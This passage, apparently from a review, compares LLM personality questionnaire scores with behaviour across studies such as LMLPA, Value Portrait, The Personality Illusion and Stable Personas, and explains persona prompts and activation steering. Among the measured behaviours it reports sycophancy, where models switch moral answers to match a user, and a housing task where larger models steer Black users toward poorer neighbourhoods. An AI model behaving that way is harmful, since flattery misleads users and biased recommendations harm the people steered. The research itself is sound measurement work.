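The users in these 20 messages wanted help, and the raters scored how the model helped them. In other studies that score free text, the model writes about itself. In *LMLPA* (Language Model Linguistic Personality Assessment), Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) turned the 44 BFI items into open questions such as "To what extent do you produce lengthy responses?", which is meant to measure extraversion. Their prompt introduces a personality test and requires a one-sentence answer containing "always", "often", "sometimes", "rarely" or "never". An LLM judge, usually GPT-4-Turbo, then rates the sentence from 1 to 5.

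Zheng and colleagues wanted to reduce the effect of option order. Reversing the rating scale changed GPT-4-Turbo's score on 16 of the 44 items in the ordinary BFI, but on only six with the open questions. For the open questions, however, they reversed the scale shown to the judge, not anything shown to the model that answered. When they reversed the list of frequency words in the question prompt, GPT-4-Turbo chose a different word for eight questions, though in one case the two answers meant the same thing. Open answers therefore seem to reduce the problem, but by less than the drop from 16 to six suggests.

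GPT-4-Turbo's ratings of these sentences correlated at 0.83 to 0.88 with those of three human raters. Such agreement is easy when every sentence contains a word like "always" or "rarely". In the study by Contreras, human and LLM ratings of single replies correlated at between 0.14 for deference and 0.60 for guardedness. An LLM that rates self-descriptions accurately may be much worse at recognising a trait in an answer about another topic, such as steak.

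Zheng and colleagues also report alphas of 0.87 to 0.94, though their analysis found four components instead of five. The respondents were 250 persona prompts for GPT-4-Turbo, each describing the character's level on one trait with phrases such as "very warm" and "very kind". These figures mostly show how consistently the model plays a character described in the prompt.

Although the answers are free text, the method is still self-report, because the judge scores what the model claims about its habits. A model can write "I rarely produce lengthy responses" and then give the next user a thousand-word answer. The correlation of 0.12 between self-reported verbosity and word count makes this a realistic concern. A researcher can check whether a text measure is self-report by asking if the score would change when the model made the opposite claim about itself but treated its users the same way.

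Some texts fall between the two kinds. *Personality Vector* (2025), which tests a way of altering a model's personality, had models answer BFI items in their own words and used a GPT model to convert the answers to a five-point scale. As with LMLPA, the conversion agreed closely with human judgement (0.92), and the result is still self-report. The models also wrote 300-word self-introductions, in which the program LIWC-22 counted types of words that earlier research had linked to each trait.

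Word counts can pick up a style that the model does not claim to have, but in a self-introduction, word choice depends heavily on what the model claims about itself. A model that says it loves parties and meeting friends will use many social words, whether or not it is sociable with users. If it also scores as sociable on the questionnaire, the two measures may agree only because the model described itself the same way twice.

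## Do a model's replies and choices in concrete situations match its self-report?

Contreras compared self-reports with free text, but his raters had to judge how guarded or wordy each reply was, and their ratings were noisy. Four other research groups used measures of behaviour that need less judgement. They recorded the probability of a prepared reply, the number of cards a model turns over in a gamble, the action it recommends to a user, or the neighbourhoods it suggests to someone moving house. Questionnaire scores predicted behaviour poorly in all four studies, though the measures of behaviour probably account for some of the mismatch.

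### The probability of a prepared reply

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025, revised 2026), Song, Choi and colleagues built two profiles for each of eight open models from the Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. One profile came from the BFI-44 and a ten-item version, the BFI-10. They presented the answer options in both orders and averaged the results. They also gave the models two questionnaires on ten basic human values, such as power, security and benevolence.

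The other profile came from Value Portrait, a collection of 104 real queries with five prepared replies each. Some are messages to chatbots, and others come from Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby. In an earlier study, 681 people filled in the BFI-10 and rated how close the replies were to their own thinking. A reply counts as agreeable if its ratings correlated at 0.30 or more with the raters' agreeableness scores. The link between reply and trait therefore comes from the raters' answers, not from the opinion of a researcher or an LLM judge.

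Song and colleagues calculated the probability that a model would give each prepared reply, and took the logarithm. A model's score for trait *c* is

score(*c*) = average over queries *s* of [average over the replies *r* to *s* tagged *c* of log P(*r* | *s*)].

Suppose one query has two agreeable replies, with log-probabilities of −150 and −170, and another has one, at −200. The averages for the two queries are −160 and −200, so the agreeableness score is their mean, −180. If the same model's extraversion score is −190, agreeableness ranks above extraversion in its profile. Averaging within each query before averaging across queries keeps a query with many agreeable replies from dominating the score.

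The researchers then compared how the two methods rank the five traits within each model. Gemma 3 27B rated itself highest on agreeableness and lowest on neuroticism. Among the prepared replies, it gave extraverted ones the highest average probability, followed by neurotic ones, and conscientious ones the lowest. Its rank correlation between the BFI-44 and the replies is −0.50. This table gives the averages for all eight models:

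| Comparison | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| BFI-44 and BFI-10 | 0.77 |
| BFI-44 and reply probabilities | 0.26 |
| BFI-10 and reply probabilities | 0.11 |

For values, the two questionnaires correlated at 0.74 with each other but at 0.31 and 0.28 with the replies. This difference was statistically significant for both traits and values.

The individual correlations are very imprecise because each one compares only five ranks. If the rankings were unrelated, each correlation would have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the average over eight independent models would have a standard deviation of about 0.18. The average of 0.26 is therefore compatible with either no agreement or moderate agreement. The comparison also shows only whether a model is more agreeable than it is extraverted, while the buyer wants to know whether it is more agreeable than another model.

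Longer prepared replies are less probable, but correcting for length changed the two trait correlations only to 0.17 and 0.14, so length does not explain the mismatch. Errors in the trait tags are a more serious concern. Only about 46 people rated each reply, so about 2% of the time a reply unrelated to a trait would still reach the 0.30 correlation needed for a tag. Over 520 replies and five traits, this would produce roughly 55 false tags, about a quarter of the 228 in the collection. The evidence is weakest for neuroticism, because only five queries have a reply with that tag.

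The prepared replies are also not always what a model would write. Song and colleagues had each model write ten replies to every query, then ranked these and the five prepared replies by probability. The most probable prepared reply had a median rank of 4 out of 15, but the models differed widely. The median was 1 for the two GPT-OSS models and 11 for the two Gemma models, which means that all ten of a Gemma model's own replies were typically more probable than any prepared one. Song and colleagues place their measure between a questionnaire and free writing, and recommend also analyzing open-ended replies.

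### Do people pass the same test?

A mismatch in models would mean little if people's questionnaire scores were unrelated to the replies they identify with. Song and colleagues checked this with the 559 raters whose records were complete. They derived the tags from four-fifths of the raters and tested them on the rest. People gave higher ratings to replies that matched their own questionnaire profile, a result very unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.001).

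The relationship was tiny, though, with a partial correlation of 0.034 for traits and 0.060 for values. Each rating concerns one reply, and questionnaires predict single acts poorly. Most participants rated replies to only eight queries, too few for the researchers to calculate a stable reply profile for each person and compare it with the models' figures. The check shows that some agreement should exist, but not how much to expect.

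One of Song and colleagues' main findings is that a model gives similar scores to BFI-44 items that measure the same trait, but its reply probabilities don't cluster by trait. A second human check weakens this finding. They measured clustering as the share of variance in item scores that the trait labels explain. It averaged 0.49 for the BFI-44, compared with about 0.09 for randomly shuffled labels. For the reply probabilities it was about 0.02, no better than shuffling. They argue that a stable disposition should produce clustering in both.

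Scoring the replies by people's ratings instead of model probabilities produced clustering for values (0.084, against 0.023 by chance) but no clear clustering for the Big Five (0.032, against 0.018). If people's ratings of these replies do not cluster by trait, the lack of clustering in the models' probabilities is not evidence that the models lack traits. It is stronger evidence in the case of values, because people's ratings did cluster there.

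### Recognising what an item measures

Song and colleagues suspected that the clustering on questionnaires arises because it is obvious which trait each item measures. For example, "Has a forgiving nature" is easy to recognize as an agreeableness item. They called this transparency and tested for it by showing seven of the models an item with a trait's definition and asking whether the item measures that trait.

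They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of the true cases it finds. If a model says yes to ten items, eight of them correctly, and nine items actually belong to the trait, the two shares are 0.80 and 0.89, and F1 is 0.84. The models' average F1 was 0.83 on the BFI-44, 0.80 on the BFI-10 and 0.09 on the Value Portrait replies.

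Random guessing scores higher on the questionnaire items than on the replies. Each trait has about nine of the 44 items on the BFI-44, so a model that answered yes at random half the time would get an F1 of about 0.29. Each trait or value has on average only 34 of the 520 replies, so the same guessing would get about 0.12. The prompt also set a stricter criterion for the replies, which had to "primarily" measure the trait. Even so, the models clearly recognised the questionnaire items and did no better than guessing on the replies.

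To find out whether recognition causes the clustering, the researchers rewrote all the items to describe concrete acts. "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". "Can be somewhat careless" became a statement about sending an email before noticing that the attachment is missing. All eight models answered both versions:

| Average for eight models | Original BFI-44 | Rewritten BFI-44 |
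|---|---|---|
| Recognition of the trait (F1) | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Clustering by trait | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Rank correlation with reply probabilities | 0.26 | 0.46 |

Clustering fell in every model (*p* = 0.004). On the longer values questionnaire it fell from 0.53 to 0.43, a drop that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.078).

The experiment shows that clustering depends heavily on wording, but rewriting the items made them narrower as well as less transparent. "Is outgoing, sociable" became "leaves a party with three new phone numbers", which many sociable people never do and a chat assistant cannot do. People's answers to the new items would probably cluster less too, but the study had no human respondents for them. Clustering halved even though the models still recognised most of the rewritten items.

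A model can show high clustering without recognising the traits. Suppose it always picks the answer that makes it look good. After reverse-scoring, it gets 5 on every item for agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion and openness, and 1 on every neuroticism item. The trait labels then explain all the variance, and clustering reaches its maximum of 1. This requires only telling good answers from bad ones. Rewriting the items makes that harder, as well as making the traits harder to recognise, so the drop in clustering could reflect weaker social desirability bias rather than weaker recognition of the five traits.

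### Demographic personas

In a further experiment, Song and colleagues gave seven of the models a persona prompt that specified a sex, an age group, a political leaning or a level of education. They compared the resulting changes in values with differences between real groups among 37,398 respondents to the European Social Survey. They did not test the Big Five, which the survey does not measure. They measured the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two sets of changes point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

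The average similarity was 0.60 and 0.47 on the two values questionnaires, but −0.03 for the reply probabilities. So a model told that it was over 80 answered the questionnaires somewhat like old people do, but didn't favour replies that fit old people's values.

The results for opposite personas suggest why the average is near zero. Changes in reply probabilities resembled the human pattern for the left-wing persona (0.65) but ran opposite to it for the right-wing persona (−0.69). The figures for the female and male personas were 0.62 and −0.59. Women and men in the survey differ from the overall average in opposite directions, so if a model's replies changed in the same way for both personas, the change would match one group's pattern and run opposite to the other's, as it does here. The reply probabilities may therefore respond to the presence of a persona and hardly at all to its content.

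### Gambles, moral dilemmas and confidence ratings

Prepared replies show what a model is likely to write, but some traits concern decisions. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, adapted tasks that psychologists use to observe behaviour and tested 12 instruction-tuned models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also completed the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, the ability to control oneself and pursue goals. The tasks gave five measures:

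- For risk-taking, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, where good cards earn points and bad ones lose them.
- For stereotyping, it matches names typical of two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad".
- For honesty about its knowledge, it answers factual questions and states its confidence, which the researchers compare with its accuracy.
- For self-reflective honesty, it reviews the answer and states its confidence again, and a large change counts as inconsistency.
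- For sycophancy, it answers a moral dilemma and then sees the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion. Changing its answer to match counts as sycophantic.

Han and colleagues used human research to predict the direction of the association between each trait and each task. For instance, more self-regulation should go with less risk-taking. In models, about 24% of the associations were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the predicted direction, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

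The share of significant results is well above the 5% expected by chance. Some traits may relate to behaviour differently than they do in people, or the analysis may have treated similar runs as more independent than they were. Larger models did somewhat better. Associations had the expected direction in 68% of cases for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B, but only the Qwen result was clearly above 50%, and one such result among 12 models could be due to chance.

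These figures for single models compare runs of the same model. Each model completed everything 27 times, three times under each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures. The analysis tests whether a model behaves differently in runs where it reports more of a trait, after adjusting for prompt and temperature. The remaining variation between runs is mostly chance and is little evidence of how models differ from each other. If a model were consistently agreeable and consistently sycophantic, this analysis would find no association between the two.

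The study also compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions on the questionnaires. The tuned models scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism. Each increase of one standard deviation in openness multiplied the odds that the answers came from a tuned model by about 4.4. Tuned models also varied less between runs on every trait except agreeableness. Their self-regulation scores were related to all five traits, while those of the base models were clearly related only to conscientiousness and agreeableness. Post-training made self-descriptions steadier and more coherent, but the base models did not do the behavioural tasks, so the study cannot show whether post-training also widened the gap between self-report and behaviour.

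Han and colleagues then told the models to be agreeable, using three styles of persona prompt, and tested how well questionnaire scores and behaviour predicted whether the persona was present. A one-standard-deviation increase in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that it was present by at least 36, compared with at most 1.4 for the same increase in sycophancy. A persona with high self-regulation also raised self-reported self-regulation but had no reliable effect on risk-taking.

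Persona prompts therefore changed the questionnaire scores far more than they changed the two behaviours. But sycophancy is a doubtful test of agreeableness. A compassionate and trusting person doesn't have to give up a moral judgement when someone disagrees, and an agreeable persona that held its position would count here as a failure. Risk-taking is a closer match for self-regulation, though a self-controlled player might reasonably turn over many cards in a card game with known odds.

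### Scenarios built from questionnaire statements

A mismatch is easier to interpret if the behaviour corresponds to a particular questionnaire item. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) turned questionnaire statements into situational judgement tests, which describe a realistic situation and ask what to do. The tests covered empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness.

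The researchers began with 260 statements, removed those that could not be expressed as advice, such as one about sweating when anxious, and rephrased the remaining 155. For example, a statement about putting oneself in another person's shoes when upset became a recommendation to do so. A language model then generated 16 scenarios for each statement, each with one action that follows the statement and one that goes against it. The researchers kept the 2,262 scenarios that three human checkers unanimously approved, and asked ten other people which action they preferred in each.

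The 25 models in the study wrote advice in their own words instead of choosing from a list. They were instructed to commit to one course of action, and an LLM judge matched their advice to one of the two actions. Matching advice to an action is easier than rating how empathetic a reply is, and the judge agreed with the researchers on all 100 replies they checked by hand.

Models' self-reports poorly predicted the advice they gave in concrete scenarios. For example, models frequently endorsed statements about thinking before acting, but often recommended the impulsive action. This mismatch is more informative than one between agreeableness and sycophancy because the statement and the scenario concern the same behaviour.

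Unlike the other designs, this one compares models with human choices. Suppose nine of ten people would stay composed in a tense meeting, but a model recommends showing anger in 14 of its 20 sampled replies. The model chooses composure only 30% of the time, which puts it on the opposite side of 50% from people, so it contradicts the consensus. When people largely agreed, some of the leading models contradicted them in 15 to 20% of scenarios, and small models often matched people no better than chance. Several models tended to encourage emotional expression where people preferred composure.

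Where people were evenly divided, a single model gave the same recommendation in more than 91% of its replies on average, and ten models from different families agreed with each other at least 83% of the time. Such uniform advice leaves fewer differences between models for a questionnaire to predict. The same range restriction affects correlations across similar assistants.

The main weakness is that the scenarios measure a model's advice to users rather than its own conduct. A cautious person may still tell a timid friend to act at once. The checkers also kept only genuine dilemmas, in which there is a good reason to go against the statement, so even people who endorse thinking before acting would sometimes recommend the impulsive action. To show that models are less consistent than people, researchers would need to give the same people both the questionnaire and the scenarios.

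### Sexism, racism and morality

The same problem appears outside personality. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values. They then compared the scores with how the models handled ordinary requests, leaving out one model that did not follow the instructions for these tasks well enough.

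The questionnaires looked reasonable on their own. Most models gave the same answers to reworded items about as often as 144 people did. The models' sexism and racism scores correlated at 0.47, roughly as in human research, but with 17 models the 95% interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.78. Reversing the answer options also changed many answers. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of the sexism items, and Gemma 3 1B changed its answer to every racism item.

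Questionnaire scores had, at best, weak positive correlations with behaviour. For sexism and racism the correlations were negative, so models that looked less prejudiced on the questionnaire tended to show more bias in their behaviour. Unstable answers can push a correlation towards zero but cannot easily make it negative, so another cause must be involved.

For racism, that cause may be the model's ability. In the housing task, users moving to one of ten American cities say that they are white or Black and ask the model to pick five neighbourhoods from a list of 20. Jung and colleagues rate each neighbourhood on income, unemployment and similar indicators, then subtract the average rating of the neighbourhoods suggested to Black users from the average for white users. The difference was 0.01 for Gemma 3 1B and 2.37 for Gemma 3 27B. In the Qwen 2.5 family, it rose steadily with model size,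 from 0.86 at 7B to 3.21 at 72B.

A model can steer Black users towards poorer areas only if it knows which areas are poor, so a very small model that picks names almost at random will show no bias. Larger models know more about cities and also give more acceptable answers to a racism questionnaire. This would produce a negative correlation between questionnaire racism scores and steering even if no model's questionnaire answers influenced its recommendations. Users are harmed either way, and a safety assessor relying on the questionnaire would have worried about the wrong models.

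The measure of sexism has a more basic flaw. Each model wrote 48 reference letters, half for a woman called Kelly and half for a man called Joseph, and a program counted stereotyped words such as "warm" and "leader". A score above 1 means the letters follow gender stereotypes, and all 16 models scored between 1.42 and 1.75. But the published list of stereotypically female words includes "her" and "him" and leaves out "his", even though "her" is the female equivalent of both "him" and "his". If the program applied the list as printed, it would count more "female" words in a letter for Kelly than in a letter for Joseph that differed only in its pronouns. Part of every model's score would then come from this difference in pronouns, and differences between models would partly reflect how often their letters use pronouns.

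The moral questionnaire was little better at predicting the models' advice. GPT-4o judged whether each model's advice on everyday dilemmas supported values such as fairness or respect for authority, and its judgements matched human ones in 88% of a sample of 100. The models gave similar advice, with fairness supported in 59% to 71% of it for every model, so there were few differences for the questionnaire to predict.

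### Why would self-report and behaviour differ?

One explanation is that models recognise a questionnaire and answer it differently from an ordinary request. If so, disguising the items should bring questionnaire answers closer to behaviour. In the rewriting experiment, the average rank correlation with reply probabilities rose from 0.26 to 0.46 for traits and from 0.31 to 0.42 for values. These increases are small and come from eight models, and they may also reflect the rewritten items being more concrete, like the replies.

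Jung and colleagues suggest that statements like "Women are too easily offended" may trigger the caution that developers train into models on sensitive topics, while a request for a reference letter does not. This related cause does not require a model to recognise a psychological test. It could explain the results for sexism and racism, but it is less plausible for an item about being talkative.

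Another explanation is that post-training changes how a model describes itself without changing its behaviour to match. Only Song and colleagues measured both self-reports and replies in base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Self-reported agreeableness rose after tuning in all four pairs of models, by 0.56 points on average. Across agreeableness and two values related to kindness, questionnaire scores rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, while scores for the models' replies rose in seven and fell in five.

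Tuning shifted the ten values in the replies similarly across model pairs, with an average cosine similarity of 0.78, but these shifts did not resemble those on the questionnaire (−0.10). For the Big Five, the average rank correlation between questionnaire and replies was 0.53 in the base models and 0.28 in the tuned ones. The correlation fell in two pairs and stayed the same in the other two. This is the most direct evidence that post-training can weaken the match between a model's self-description and its behaviour, though four pairs are too few to establish it.

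Post-training may also teach models to answer consistently when they recognize an item's subject. On the original values questionnaire, post-training increased clustering from 0.42 to 0.61, but on the rewritten version it made no difference. The BFI-44 showed no such pattern, so this explanation may not apply to personality.

A mismatch between a model's self-report and its behavior may also be a sensible exception to a general preference. A model that values thinking before acting should still tell someone to leave a burning building at once. Reply probabilities and card games cannot separate such exceptions from inconsistencies, because neither comes with a standard for what the situation requires. The scenarios of Taubenfeld and colleagues provide one in the form of people's choices. If a model endorses caution but recommends the impulsive action, the situation probably justifies the recommendation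 when most people choose that action too, and probably does not when nearly everyone chooses the cautious one.

The exception is harder to defend in the housing task, where the two requests differ only in whether the user is white or Black. The difference in answers might reflect an assumption that Black users want to live in areas with many Black residents, but the user has not said so, and the assumption sends them to poorer neighbourhoods. A safety assessor can run paired requests like these without a questionnaire and judge the model's answer to one user against its answer to the other.

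## Does an assigned personality show up in both questionnaire and text?

Questionnaire scores and text agree far better when researchers give a model a personality before testing it, either by describing the personality in the prompt or by altering the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Scores collected this way form an enacted profile, while a default profile describes the model without such instruction or alteration. In studies by Han and colleagues and by Song and colleagues, questionnaire answers followed the prompted persona, but behaviour mostly did not. Studies that used more explicit or more detailed descriptions found that both changed together.

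### Personas at nine levels

Serapio-García and colleagues tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral and GPT families. The results below come from their preprint. A journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, according to St John's College, Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*.

In the first experiment, the persona prompts did not mention any trait. The researchers combined 50 short biographies with 25 variations of the instructions and answer options, and gave each model the IPIP-NEO, the BFI-44 and 11 tests of related characteristics. This table shows how strongly the two personality questionnaires correlated in some of the models:

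| Model | Same trait | Different traits |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B (base) | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Llama 2 70B (base) | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.42 |

Base models failed every check, and larger instruction-tuned models generally did better than smaller ones. Cronbach's alpha for PaLM 62B ranged from −0.55 to 0.67 across traits, while Flan-PaLM 62B, an instruction-tuned model of the same size, had reliabilities in the mid to high 0.90s. Related tests also correlated in the expected directions. For example, conscientiousness correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement in Flan-PaLM 540B.

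The researchers required same-trait correlations to exceed different-trait correlations by at least 0.40 on average. GPT-4o met this threshold, but GPT-3.5 Turbo did not. Even so, an average correlation of 0.42 between different traits is high. In the Norwegian BFI-2 study, people's extraversion and agreeableness correlated at 0.05. Every test also used the same combinations of biography, instruction and answer format, so if one format made a model choose higher numbers, it would do so in all the tests, which could add to the correlations between them.

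In a second experiment, the researchers described the trait itself in the prompt. They collected 104 adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative", and used words such as "a bit" and "extremely" to define nine levels of each trait. A character at level 4 of extraversion is "a bit introverted" and "a bit silent", while one at level 9 is extremely extraverted and extremely talkative. They combined each level with all 50 biographies, which gave 450 prompts per trait and 2,250 in total.

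In 11 of the 12 models tested, the prompted level and the questionnaire score had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80. GPT-4o's median extraversion score rose from 1.02 at the lowest level to 4.90 at the highest. A high rank correlation can also occur with a much smaller change. For extraversion in Mistral 7B Instruct, the correlation was 0.80, but the median score rose only from 2.32 to 3.10.

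Controlling all five traits at once was harder than controlling one. The researchers used all 32 combinations of extremely high and extremely low traits, so a character could be both very kind and very disorganised. GPT-4o's high and low scores differed by 2.52 points on average, compared with about 3.54 when the prompt described one trait at a time.

### From questionnaire to social media posts

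To check the scores against text, Serapio-García and colleagues had four models write Facebook status updates from the same 2,250 descriptions. They scored the updates with Apply Magic Sauce, a program that estimates personality from text and whose developers trained it on people's status updates. Questionnaire and text scores correlated at 0.67 on average across traits and models, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. The next table gives the rank correlation between the level in the prompt and the score of the text:

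| Model | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.47 |

This is much stronger agreement than any study has found between models without personas. The prompt alone could produce it, however. Suppose the questionnaire score Q and the text score T both depend on the prompted level P and have nothing else in common. Their correlation is then

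*r*(Q, T) = *r*(Q, P) × *r*(P, T).

For GPT-4o, the average correlations with the prompted level are 0.97 for the questionnaire and 0.82 for the text, so the formula predicts a correlation of 0.79 between the two. For Flan-PaLM 540B, it predicts 0.96 × 0.68, or 0.65. The average prediction for the four models is 0.73, slightly above the observed 0.67. The comparison is rough because the inputs are rank correlations for one prompted trait at a time, but it still shows that the shared prompt is enough to explain the agreement.

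The comparison with people is also uneven because extreme characters are as common as average ones. The 450 prompts for each trait are spread equally over nine levels. If GPT-4o's extraversion scores were evenly spaced across those levels, from 1.02 to 4.90, their standard deviation would be about 1.25. Suppose the standard deviation among people is 0.6. If the text measure were equally noisy for both groups, a correlation of 0.83 between level and text would drop to about 0.58 among characters who differed only as much as people do.

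Some of the posts also repeat the prompt, although Serapio-García and colleagues chose status updates partly because they expected models to draw on broader associations instead of reusing the adjectives. The prompt for high agreeableness contains the words "moral" and "honest", and one resulting update calls the writer's mother "the most moral person I know" and says honesty is the most important quality in life. The prompt for low openness contains "socially conservative", and the published example is an argument with a liberal. Status updates are also mostly about the writer, so they are closer to self-report than a reply to a user's question would be.

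### What happens when the persona is missing

In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) included a condition with no persona, so enacted and default profiles can be compared directly. They studied attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), which is not one of the Big Five but also varies by degree. They wrote personas with low, moderate and high symptom levels, each in three wordings, and gave them to seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

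Each model described a typical workday and completed a 12-item ADHD questionnaire, 50 times per condition. Three LLM judges, who could not see the persona, rated the description with the version of the questionnaire meant for observers. Both versions run from 0 to 36:

| Persona | Average self-report | Average observer rating |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.22 | 0.35 |
| Moderate | 18.50 | 15.60 |
| High | 29.00 | 20.00 |
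| None | 14.70 | 2.19 |

The persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in self-reports and 89.5% of the variance in observer ratings. Differences between models accounted for 0.3% and 2.6%, and prompt wording for less than 1%. None of these factors explained the remaining 6.8% and 7.2%.

These percentages depend on how different the personas are. If the personas' averages were half as far apart and nothing else changed, the persona's share of the variance in self-reports would drop to about 75% and the residual would rise to about 22%. The residual includes both run-to-run noise and differences in how models play a particular persona, because the analysis did not estimate these differences separately. With the moderate persona, for example, Claude's average self-report was 15.7 and GPT OSS's was 22.1.

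Five psychologists rated 20 of the descriptions, and their average ratings agreed closely with those of the LLM judges (intraclass correlation 0.95, interval 0.57 to 0.99). This is reassuring, but only two of the seven models wrote those 20 descriptions, and 18 were written under a persona. Telling a strongly inattentive character from an organised one is easier than detecting small differences between ordinary assistants.

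Without a persona, the two methods disagreed. The models' self-reports were close to those of the moderate persona, but their descriptions read almost like those of the low persona. Linear interpolation between the low and moderate personas gives an observer rating of about 12.2 for a self-report of 14.7, but the actual rating was 2.19. A researcher who trusted the self-report because it worked well for the personas would greatly overestimate how many symptoms the default text shows.

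Part of the gap may come from the task. A questionnaire requires an answer about restlessness or distraction, and a model without a persona may choose options near the middle. But a workday story can leave those subjects out, and observers will then give a low rating. Whatever the cause, the two methods agreed for models with personas but not for the default.

### Personas in long conversations

In a second experiment, the models talked for 18 turns with a partner that asked simple, neutral questions. The self-reports hardly changed. With the high persona, the average was 28.2 after six turns and 28.4 after 18. Over the same period, the observer rating fell from 17.5 to 14.0 with the high persona and from 13.2 to 10.8 with the moderate persona. With the high persona, GPT 5.1's observer rating fell by 5.5 points and Claude's by 1.6.

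The judges rated the whole conversation up to each point, so the latest turns may have changed more than the average ratings show. If a rating is roughly an average over the text so far, turns 13 to 18 alone would score about 11.4. But Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the conversations may have moved away from topics that reveal symptoms, or that the judges may treat longer texts differently. The judges also agreed less with each other as the conversations went on.

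Self-report may be steadier because the model can refer to the description of its persona each time it answers a questionnaire. In conversation, the persona has to influence what the model writes about everyday topics such as lunch or a meeting. A researcher therefore could not tell by repeating the questionnaire that a simulated patient had begun to sound like everyone else.

### Life stories from real profiles

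Personas made from adjectives are cruder than people, who combine many traits at moderate levels. *Stories of Your Life as Others* (Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic, 2026) instead used the questionnaire answers of 290 real participants, with the six-trait HEXACO-60 as the main measure.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a prompt of about 1,000 words from each participant's answers, biographical facts and a description of their appearance. GPT-4.1 then played that person in a 24-part interview about their life. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read only the interview and filled in the HEXACO-60 on the person's behalf.

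The recovered scores correlated at 0.75 on average with the participants' own scores, from 0.68 for conscientiousness to 0.83 for extraversion. The average varied only between 0.72 and 0.75 across nine combinations of three writer models and three scorer models. When the scorer read the persona prompt instead of the interview, the correlation was 0.88, so the story kept most of the information in the prompt.

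Wigler and colleagues also checked whether the scorer relied on copied questionnaire items or biographical clues. They searched for copied items and found no sentence that closely reproduced one. They then removed the biographical details from the persona prompts and asked other models to match each interview to one of five stripped prompts. Two models that had not helped remove those details were right 79% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

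These checks make it likely that the stories convey personality. But as Wigler and colleagues caution, 0.75 is still not comparable with the human correlations of about 0.4 between self-reports and text. GPT-4.1 was given a summary of the questionnaire answers, which people writing about their lives don't have. For the same reason, the human retest correlation of about 0.89, which the researchers use as a ceiling, is not a real upper limit. It reflects how much people's answers change over 13 days, whereas the first model in this chain received the exact answers that the last one had to recover.

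The researchers suggest that Han and colleagues found little effect of personas on behaviour because their prompts were too short. Longer prompts may well help, but a trait is much easier to express in a life interview, where a character can talk about their feelings and relationships, than in the card game that Han and colleagues used. A fair test of this explanation would have the 1,000-word personas play the same card game.

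### Adding a trait inside the model

Activation steering gives a model a trait without describing that trait in the prompt. Each layer of a language model represents every word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers look for a direction in these numbers that distinguishes text expressing a trait from text expressing its opposite, then shift the activations in that direction.

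The simplest method subtracts one average from another. Suppose a layer used only two numbers, with an average of (4, 5) for extraverted statements and (1, 1) for introverted ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5. Dividing by that length gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). In general, the steered activation is

*h*′ = *h* + β*v*/‖*v*‖,

where *h* is the original activation, *v* is the difference between the averages, ‖*v*‖ is its length and β is the strength of the push. With β = 5, an activation of (2, 2) becomes (5, 6). A negative β makes the model more introverted. The later layers continue from the altered numbers, and the model's parameters stay the same.

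Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, compared this method with prompting and fine-tuning, which is further training on examples. They scored extraversion in three ways. The models answered a questionnaire, replied to scenarios that GPT-4o then rated, and wrote text for a classifier that had learned to recognise traits from people's essays. The researchers report most fully on Llama 3.1 8B, and the methods did not have the same effect on all three measures:

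- Prompts that included examples separated extraverted from introverted text most clearly, especially on the essay classifier. On the scenarios, though, nearly every extraverted reply got the maximum score.
- Fine-tuned models did well on the questionnaire but worse on the scenarios and the essay classifier.
- Steering a few middle layers matched or beat the best prompt on the scenarios and the essay classifier. Steering every layer made the questionnaire results worse.

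Their experiments on emotions show an even clearer difference between free text and questionnaires. One way of steering all layers produced the intended emotion in 52.6% of open-ended answers, and the text remained fluent. When the same steered model had to choose its current emotion from a list, it never chose the intended one. The researchers found that steering all layers can disrupt even simple tasks, so the model may have lost the ability to handle the multiple-choice format. Still, someone using only the questionnaire would have concluded that the steering had no effect.

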